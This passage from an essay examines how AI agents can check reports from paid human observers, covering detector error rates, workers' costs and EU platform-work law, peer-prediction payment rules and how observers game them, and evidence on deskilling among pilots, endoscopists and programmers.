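People are poor at telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. In an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers, over 12,500 people were right 62% of the time, when guessing would get about 50% (Roca et al., 2025, *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-generated Images?*). Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time. Generators have improved since, so people would probably do worse now, and a detector usually has to be retrained to keep up with new generators.

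Even 95% accuracy causes trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 19. If one picture in 200 is fake, then among 10,000 pictures:

- 50 are fake, and the detector flags about 48 of them.
- 9,950 are real, and it flags about 498 of them.

So about 91% of the flagged pictures are genuine. A flag justifies asking for another picture or sending a second observer, but not closing someone's account.

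### Who pays for the proof

Observers usually aren't paid for the time they spend providing evidence. A $10 visit that takes 20 minutes pays $30 an hour. Another ten minutes of filming, uploading and answering follow-up questions cuts that to $20, and if the checker wrongly rejects one report in five, the average falls to $16. These figures leave out the unpaid time spent finding tasks.

Workers on RentAHuman may earn nothing. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who made no money, and Mehta and Deshkumar's test task also went unpaid. In India, workers complained that they could lose a day's wages when the jobs programme's app failed to upload a photo.

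Asking for proof also reduces workers' privacy. A worker who sends an identity document and a location to an anonymous requester can't know who will see them, and a public post from a personal account may stay online long after the $10 task is finished. YeckehZaare cites research indicating that workers may avoid tasks that track them. Strict demands for proof could therefore drive away careful, honest people but do little to deter a cheat using a stolen account, because the information exposed would be the account owner's.

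Automated checkers can also cause people to lose their jobs. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and covers deactivations of all kinds, not just disputes about evidence, but it suggests that wrongful deactivation is common.

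In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it dropped these policies years ago, now uses human review and will appeal, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

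### What European law requires

The Dutch authority relied on the EU's general data-protection law. A newer law deals with platform work specifically. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. Several of its rules bear directly on proof:

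- Platforms must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, what automated systems monitor and on what grounds they may suspend an account or refuse payment.
- They may not collect personal data when someone is neither working nor offering to work, so location tracking has to stop when the worker logs off.
- They may not process private conversations or data about a worker's emotional state, or identify a worker by searching a database of faces.
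- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Workers must get written reasons for a suspension or refused payment by the day it takes effect. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

The rule requiring a human decision mentions suspensions but not refused payments, so an automated checker could probably still refuse a $10 payment for a photograph, as long as the platform gave its reasons and reviewed the case on request. Self-employed people whom another EU law treats as business users do not have this right to reasons and review.

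How the directive applies is less clear when a customer's agent rejects the photograph, as can happen on RentAHuman. The directive places its duties on the platform, which could argue that it only passed on the customer's decision. Courts would first have to decide whether such a site organises the work or only introduces people to each other.

Most workers will have to wait for these rights. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Until a country writes the directive into national law, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company,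 though they can still use the data-protection law behind Uber's fine.

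## Can payment make honest reports worthwhile when nobody knows the truth?

Photographs, back-checks and sentinel tasks all give the principal something to compare a report with. Often the principal has no such comparison. A van may leave the loading bay before anyone can check the report, and no photograph can settle whether a comment is offensive. The only other evidence may be a second observer's report on the same thing.

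Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use this evidence. They pay observers according to how their reports compare with other people's, so nobody has to find out the truth.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose an AI agent sends two observers, Ana and Ben, separately to check whether a loading bay is clear, and pays each of them $1 if their answers match. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both look and answer honestly, they match when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so each earns 82 cents on average. They would each earn the full dollar by staying at home and always saying "clear".

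They don't need to plan this together. If most bays are clear, "clear" is the obvious answer for anyone who hasn't looked.

Paying for agreement can also penalize an honest report from someone who did look. Suppose 95% of bays are clear and Ana sees a van. Because she makes mistakes and blocked bays are rare, the chance that the bay really is blocked is only 32%, and the chance that Ben will report it as blocked is 36%. She can therefore expect to earn more by saying "clear". The agent would then rarely hear about blocked bays, even though it sends people to find them.

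### Two early solutions

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in 2005. It treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's. In the example above, if Ana says "blocked", the principal calculates a 36% chance that Ben will say "blocked" too. If she says "clear", that chance is only 10%. The principal then pays Ana for the forecast's accuracy, using a formula that pays the most on average when the forecast matches the true probability. She no longer has to guess Ben's most likely answer, because saying "blocked" produces the right forecast whenever she has seen a van.

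The principal needs to know beforehand how accurate the observers are and how common blocked bays are. The method can also still pay observers more for all giving the same fixed answer than for reporting honestly, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*.

Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Someone who has seen a fault usually expects more reports of it than someone who hasn't, so people who saw nothing tend to underestimate how many will report it. The principal doesn't need to know any probabilities, but the guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer the same question. A later "robust" version works with small groups, but everyone earns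 the maximum by giving the same answer.

### Subtracting the agreement that needs no looking

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own solution is to give each observer several tasks. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Ana and Ben both report on bay 1, and neither knows who the other is.
2. Ana also reports on bay 2, and Ben reports on bay 3.
3. Each earns a point if their reports on bay 1 match.
4. Each loses a point if Ana's report on bay 2 matches Ben's report on bay 3.

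Bays 2 and 3 are unrelated, so agreement between those reports shows only how often the two people would agree anyway. If both always say "clear", they gain a point and lose a point every time, for a total of 0. Answering at random also earns 0 on average, even for someone who says "clear" as often as bays are clear.

If half of all bays are clear, two honest observers who are each right 90% of the time give matching reports on the shared bay with probability 0.82 and on unrelated bays with probability 0.50. They earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 points on average. If 90% of bays are clear, each observer reports "clear" 82% of the time, so their reports on unrelated bays match with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. They then earn only about 0.115 points on average.

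In general, observers who are right with probability p earn 2(2p − 1)² × P(1 − P) points, where P is the share of bays that are clear. This shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes nearly certain, so the principal has to make each point worth more. Suppose that going to look costs an observer $5 in time and trouble:

| Share of bays that are clear | Average points for honest work | Minimum value of a point | Average pay per report if nobody can lose money |
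|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | $15.63 | $20.63 |
| 90% | 0.115 | $43.40 | $48.40 |
| 99% | 0.013 | $395 | $400 |

The last column includes one extra point per report, which Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding so that no observer owes the principal money. A principal who could collect fines would need to pay only $5 on average in every row. But few observers would accept a $395 fine for an unlucky match, so honest reports cost the most when faults are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* found much the same problem with paying for accuracy when an AI is nearly always right.

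Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that each observer does best by looking and answering honestly if everyone else does, and that no other equilibrium (stable pattern of behavior) pays more. They assume that the tasks are alike, that observers who look are right more often than wrong, and that their mistakes are independent.

A principal can do without some of these assumptions by having observers share more tasks. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, looked for payment rules under which distorting a report never raises average pay, no matter how the two observers' information is related. They proved that no useful rule of this kind exists when the number of shared tasks is fixed at three or fewer. With four or five yes-or-no tasks, there is exactly one such rule, which Yuqing Kong had already found.

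Kong's rule for four tasks splits them into two pairs and scores each pair. If Ana and Ben each answer "yes" to one task in a pair and "no" to the other, the pair scores 1 when their answers match and −1 when they are opposite. Any other pair scores 0. The payment is the product of the two scores, so anyone who always gives the same answer earns nothing. But if 90% of the bays are clear instead of half, average pay for honest work falls from about 0.10 to 0.013, a much steeper drop than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

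### How people responded in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) was the first controlled test of whether people settle on honesty under peer prediction, and its results counted against the theory. Nearly 2,000 online workers played a Halloween game in which two houses gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player received a sweet from one of the houses and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player according to what that player and the others had said.

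In the version with the simplest payments, a player who received an M&M and trusted the others to be honest could expect $0.92 for saying so and $0.67 for lying. But if all three players always said "M&M", each earned $1.50. Over 20 rounds, many groups found this out even though the players couldn't talk to each other.

| Payment rule | All honest | All give the same answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
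| "M&M" pays best if all say it | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone saying "M&M" |
| Both fixed answers pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone saying "gummy bear" |
| Giving the same answer is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% of games settled on a three-against-one split, and none on honesty |
| Giving the same answer pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of games settled on one answer, and none on honesty |
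| Flat fee | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

The third and fourth rules stopped most players from settling on one answer, but only 20% and 16% of players, respectively, were honest throughout. Far more players were honest under the flat fee, which gave them no reason either to be honest or to lie.

This is a serious result, but it doesn't show that a flat fee is best for observers. Players learned which sweet they had without any effort, so the game tested whether they would report honestly, not whether they would bother to look. They also played with the same people for 20 rounds and could see what the others had reported, whereas an AI agent can change the pairs each time and keep the reports private. The experiment also used a version of the 2005 method, not Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit cases where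 honest work takes much more effort than gaming the rule.

Other experiments were more encouraging. In a 2012 study by Leslie John and colleagues, psychologists surveyed with the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more questionable research practices than a comparison group. In the public opinion polls that Garcin and Faltings ran for *Swissnoise* (2014), peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets.

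The best field evidence comes from India, where Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of very small businesses which of their neighbours would make the best use of a cash grant. The average business earned 9.4% a month on extra capital, but those their neighbours ranked in the top third earned an estimated 24% to 30%. People distorted their answers when the answers could affect who got money, and simple changes to the rules, including payments for truthful answers, reduced the distortion. The payment rule was the robust truth serum, which Hussam and colleagues describe in an online appendix.

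In theory, the neighbours could have earned the maximum by agreeing on one answer. They probably didn't look for such a scheme, because they weren't playing repeated rounds with a table of payments in front of them. This suggests that peer prediction may work partly because people believe honesty pays, and that it could stop working once observers have had months to experiment. An agent that asks the same people hundreds of questions a week puts them in a situation closer to the repeated rounds of the Halloween game.

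### When everyone can see the same cheap clue

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule discourages fixed answers but not answers based on an irrelevant detail that both observers can see. Suppose half of all loading bays have a red door, which anyone can check on a street map. If Ana and Ben both say "clear" for red doors and "blocked" for the rest, their answers always match on the shared bay and match half the time on unrelated bays. They earn an average of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points without visiting the bays, compared with 0.32 for honest work.

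*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty always pays best if the rule uses only the observers' own reports and the principal doesn't know in advance how those reports are related. Its main example is students grading one another's essays, who can reach matching grades by judging length or spelling without reading the argument.

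Their remedy is to compare a random share of reports with a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat amount for the rest. Using peer prediction on the unchecked reports instead can do harm. Suppose the principal checks a share q of the bays, gives 1 point for each report that matches the truth, and uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the other bays. Honest work earns 0.4 points more than the red-door trick on a checked bay (0.9 instead of 0.5) but 0.18 less on an unchecked one. Honest work therefore earns more overall only if q is above 31%, even before counting the effort of looking. With flat pay on the unchecked bays, checking any share of the bays is enough if the bonus for a match is large enough.

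Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful for large numbers of tasks. The choice between random checks and peer prediction depends mainly on whether observers can all base their reports on a clue that takes little effort to get. If they have no such clue, peer prediction saves the cost of a trusted evaluator, but if they do, the principal needs some trusted checks anyway and is better off relying on them alone.

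### Observers who ask the same chatbot

A chatbot's answer is a much better shared clue than a red door, because two people who give the chatbot the same picture or text will usually get the same answer, and that answer is often right. Copying it therefore looks like honest work.

How much this matters depends on how many observers do it. Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", a chatbot is right 70% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, and honest observers are right 90% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two people who copy the chatbot earn 0.50 points each, two honest people earn 0.32, and a mixed pair earns 0.16. With random pairs, the averages are:

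| Share of observers who copy the chatbot | Average for copying | Average for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 32% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 84% | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The rule works when few people copy, because copiers are mostly compared with honest observers. When more than about a third of people copy, copying pays more than honest work, even if honest work takes no effort, so more people have a reason to start copying.

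Real platforms fall on both sides of that line. Veselovsky and colleagues' 2023 estimate for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk was at or above it, though their summarising task suited chatbots especially well. Two years later, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. They suspected chatbot use in 83.7% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific.

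Those figures come from about 50 people on each platform. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, so they relied on whether participants copied and pasted text and whether they admitted using one. Some who said "yes" may have been clicking at random. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

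Measures to discourage AI use had mixed effects. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific users not to use AI, suspected cases fell from four people to none, but that could easily be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%. In addition, 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Later evidence from Prolific also points to low AI use. In June 2026, 73% of the respondents in *Hybrid Panels* (2026) said they didn't use AI in their work there, and the rest said they used it only for small changes of wording. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) links the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. AI use was rare and a small group of workers accounted for most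 of it, but requesters routinely approved and paid for AI-assisted work. People who share their chat histories may have less to hide than others, and the histories don't show use of other chatbots.

Fully automated respondents seem rarer still, at no more than 1% on most platforms according to the same study. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objects to Prolific's own reassuring research because the company has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector.

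### Paying only for what the chatbot doesn't know

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed that the principal also ask a chatbot, group the tasks by its answer, and apply a rule like Dasgupta and Ghosh's within each group. Observers still gain when they match on a shared task, but the unrelated tasks used for the subtraction must come from the same group.

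On the tasks in the example above to which the chatbot answered "yes", two people who copy it always say "yes". They match every time on both shared and unrelated tasks, so they earn 0. Honest observers disagree with the chatbot on many of the 30% of tasks it gets wrong, and tend to do so on the same ones, so they earn about 0.27 points when compared with each other.

Real chatbots don't always give the same answer, so Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of human labels. One covered 3,459 social media comments, which workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other covered 10,461 choices between two AI-written answers. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label.

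The measure was how often a genuine worker scored higher than a cheat, where guessing would give 50%. On the choices between answers, the new rule averaged 85% and the older rule 70%. In the worst tenth of the trials, the older rule fell to 43% or below, worse than guessing, while the new one fell only to 77%. On the social media comments, the new rule improved the average by only one or two percentage points.

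The rule works best if the principal uses the same model as the cheats, which is hard to arrange when workers can choose from dozens of models. It also can't reliably catch people who look at a task and then blend their own answer with the chatbot's. Some genuine workers scored below the average cheat, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but not to dismiss them.

Honest work also earns less as the chatbot improves. In the example, it earns 0.27 points if the chatbot is right 70% of the time, but only 0.013 if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. If the chatbot is right more often than the observers, the principal can ask it directly and save their fees, though not when the question is about a loading bay, which no chatbot can see.

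### Readings, bonuses and learning what to pay

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to numerical reports, such as temperature or pressure readings. Its rule scores each observer's reading and margin of error as a forecast of another observer's reading. Suppose Ana reads 60 on a gauge and is scored against Ben's reading. If she claims a typical error of 1, after allowing for Ben's own error, her penalty is 0.23 when Ben also reads 60 and 2.44 when he reads 63. If she claims an error of 3, the penalties are 0.70 and 1.81. She does best by honestly reporting how sure she is. However, this formula doesn't by itself stop everyone from reporting the gauge's usual value.

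Principals also often convert scores into simpler rewards, such as a bonus for everyone above a certain mark. A scoring rule that makes honesty best only on average can then fail, because an observer who needs an unusually high score may have a better chance with a riskier, dishonest report. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) designs scores so that, wherever the principal sets the mark, honest reporting gives an observer at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy.

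All these payments depend on things the principal may not know at first, such as how much effort a task takes. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest raising the reward over a series of trials and watching when accuracy improves. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete method for a principal who doesn't know how different observers' reports are related. Mistakes are worse here than in most trial and error, because a badly set payment can encourage lies, and the principal would then learn from false data.

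Their method therefore starts with payments generous enough to keep honesty worthwhile under a wide range of possibilities. As reports come in, it estimates how the reports are related, narrows the range and cuts the payments. Total overspending grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so with 100 times as many tasks, the principal overspends about ten times as much in total but only a tenth as much per task. Han and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

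So far they have tested the method only in simulations, and it assumes that observers care only about their pay for the current task. Real observers who know that payments will fall might hide how easy the work is, like the factory managers in Arrow's example. It also assumes that skills stay the same, although people improve with practice and get tired.

### A technician alone with a gauge

Every rule so far needs at least two people to observe the same thing. This is easy for labels, since sending a picture to five people costs almost nothing, but it is expensive for a gauge in a pumping station two hours from the nearest town, which only one technician has a reason to visit.

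Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, found a way to do without a second worker, but only if the principal can run the same worker again on the same task with no memory of the first attempt. Software can meet this condition, but a technician asked to read a gauge again will remember the first answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) likewise applies peer prediction to language models, which can answer any number of times.

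The agent could send a second technician on a randomly chosen fifth of visits and make each point worth five times as much. This would require as many extra visits as back-checking a fifth of the reports. Unlike back-checking, peer prediction doesn't require the agent to trust the second technician more than the first. But two technicians from the same small firm may well phone each other, and then their agreement isn't evidence that either report is honest.

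The second source can be a record instead of a person, and it can measure something different. If a technician reports the level in a fuel tank, the agent can compare the report with the amount recorded when the next delivery fills the tank. The comparison works if that amount depends on the true level and the technician can't know it in advance. Many gauges have no such record, which is often why someone had to read them.

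## Do people who mainly observe lose the skill to observe well?

Automation tends to take away the practice people need for the work it leaves them to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about operators who monitor an automated plant or aircraft and take control when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge predicted that an expert who only monitors a plant will eventually handle it like a beginner, because physical skills fade without use. Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. They also build knowledge mainly by acting and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned under manual control, but their successors never get that experience. Yet operators need more skill than usual when a fault occurs. The most reliable systems,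 which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore require the most training.

"Ironies of Automation" relies mostly on reasoning and a few earlier experiments, and it is about operators who may have to take control, which observers don't have to do. Some of its points still apply to observers. Plants often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge warned that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also pointed out that if a person merely carries out a computer's instructions, the computer could use a more reliable device instead, and the same is true of a person who merely reads out numbers.

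Suppose two technicians visit a pumping station, and both correctly report that a gauge reads 4.1 bar. One used to repair piston pumps and knows that the needle should tremble while the pump is running. This needle is still, so the pipe to the gauge is probably blocked and the reading may be out of date. The other technician looks just as carefully but has no reason to mention the needle.

An AI agent could make up for some of the observer's missing knowledge of pumps by asking whether the needle is moving. But it can only ask about problems it anticipates, and a skilled observer is most valuable for noticing unexpected ones.

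### Pilots who could still fly but lost track

People can still observe well but lose some of their ability to interpret what they see. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

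Recognising a failed instrument, which the second technician couldn't do, is part of observing, while choosing the next step is a decision. The study shows that these pilots' judgement was weaker than their scanning and control, but not how much judgement they had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier.

Manual skill can suffer as well. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots.

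Outside aviation, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled many experiments on unused skills in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of the original group. Physical skills held up better than mental ones. If this applies to technicians, we should expect them to still be good at reading gauges long after they have forgotten how to diagnose a pump.

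### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. Finding an adenoma is mostly observation, so it is closer to the work of a human sensor than the tasks in most deskilling studies are.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

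Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

A drop like this makes a report of no adenoma less reliable. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, then among patients whose doctor finds none, 16% would have one at the earlier detection rate and 23% at the later rate.

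But the AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The records don't include how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, which would happen if those rates had been high by chance.

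The results from days with the AI on also suggest that something else was involved. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, still below the original 28.4%. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the only change had been that doctors did worse without help, the rate with help should have been higher than before. Different patients or a heavier workload probably explain part of the drop, though the doctors may also have become less careful even with the AI on.

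It is also doubtful that these doctors lost a skill. People with 27 years of experience don't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would mean that they made less effort. An employer could help to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort by offering a large bonus for accuracy on a short test, since a bonus can quickly restore effort but not a lost skill.

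### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

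| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, adenomas, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, larger polyps, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, larger polyps, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing it. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

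The results might differ because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. Such a temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. The study excluded beginners. Its team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges.

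A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors without the AI found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. If the letter is right, an observer's score could improve while their reports became less useful. But it is hard to believe that a few boxes on a screen would make experienced doctors miss half of all cancers. The patients examined with and without the AI may have differed in some way that the matching missed.

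All three studies cover a few years at most, and longer reliance may do more damage. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence of forgetting than the colonoscopy studies provide, but it concerns carrying out procedures rather than observing.

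### Beginners who never learn

A beginner has less skill to lose than an expert but may never acquire it. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones had stopped using the AI. In this small group, the people with the most to learn relied on the AI most.

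*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how such reliance affects learning. It gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. Lenharo reports that the AI users did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors. Those questions come closest to observation, because the engineer has to spot what is wrong with something.

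Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. Those who handed it the whole job averaged 39%, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24% and were also the slowest. But each group had only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

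*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. During the middle part of the experiment, some could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal one object's position. Everyone then worked alone. People who had never had the AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The gain was 1.66 for those who had given up a larger fraction of a point for help and 1.32 for those who had given up a smaller one. All three groups improved, and the differences between them are small enough that chance could explain them. Time spent thinking before asking for help predicted improvement better than the number of requests did.

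Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also found harm in larger randomised experiments, with 1,222 people doing tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After working with AI, people did worse without it and gave up more easily. Giving up early would be a particular problem for observers, who often have to look more than once before they find anything.

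These experiments mostly concern reasoning and problem-solving, and they lasted minutes or hours. They show that people learn less from a task when a machine does the thinking, but they don't show what happens to an apprentice technician over five years.

The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that failing to learn is worse than forgetting, because a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may recover the ability, while one who never learned may not. IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) is a Chinese report on their article in *The Guardian*. Their argument is plausible, since people usually relearn things faster than they learned them. If they are right, an employer has less time to correct the problem with beginners than with experts.

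### Where the next observers will come from

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the worry about beginners into a theory of the whole economy. It argues that as computing improves, the cost of having a machine do a task falls much faster than the cost of checking the result, because checking requires experience and people have limited time. Checking therefore becomes the scarce resource, and the amount of work that machines can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check keeps growing.

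Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink as well. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and companies are automating the routine work that beginners used to do. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

Such a shortage would develop slowly. Suppose a company has 100 skilled technicians, 5% of whom leave each year, and trains five replacements a year. If it instead trains only one a year, it will still have 82 technicians after five years, and probably won't notice much difference. After 20 years it will have 49. By then, training enough new technicians could take a decade, and there would be fewer people to teach them.

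Higher pay for scarce experts should encourage more training. But an employer who pays to train a technician may lose them to a competitor who didn't, so each employer has a reason to leave training to the others. Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful about practice with AI simulations, which could show a beginner more faults in a month than a real pumping station would in years. Bainbridge had noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody knows about.

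Some skills may also stop being needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications. A technician's knowledge of pumps could also become unnecessary if an agent can recognise a blocked gauge from a short video. This is less likely for faults with signs that a camera doesn't capture, such as a smell or an unusual vibration.

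### Teaching one's replacement

Experts may also help to make themselves unnecessary by writing down what they know, because the record becomes training data for the system that replaces them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse." Each expert may gain from sharing what they know, since someone will pay for it, even if experts as a group lose.

Some experts already write their knowledge down for AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described turning unwritten know-how into instructions and standards for AI to follow. Because the survey asked what AI enabled them to do, it was unlikely to find people who were keeping their know-how to themselves.

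Workers have withheld information from employers in similar situations. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes an American machine shop where the sociologist Donald Roy worked in 1944 and 1945. Workers paid by the piece held back their output on well-paid jobs because they expected management to cut the rate if it learned how fast they could work. This was one shop, and the threat was lower pay, not replacement by a machine.

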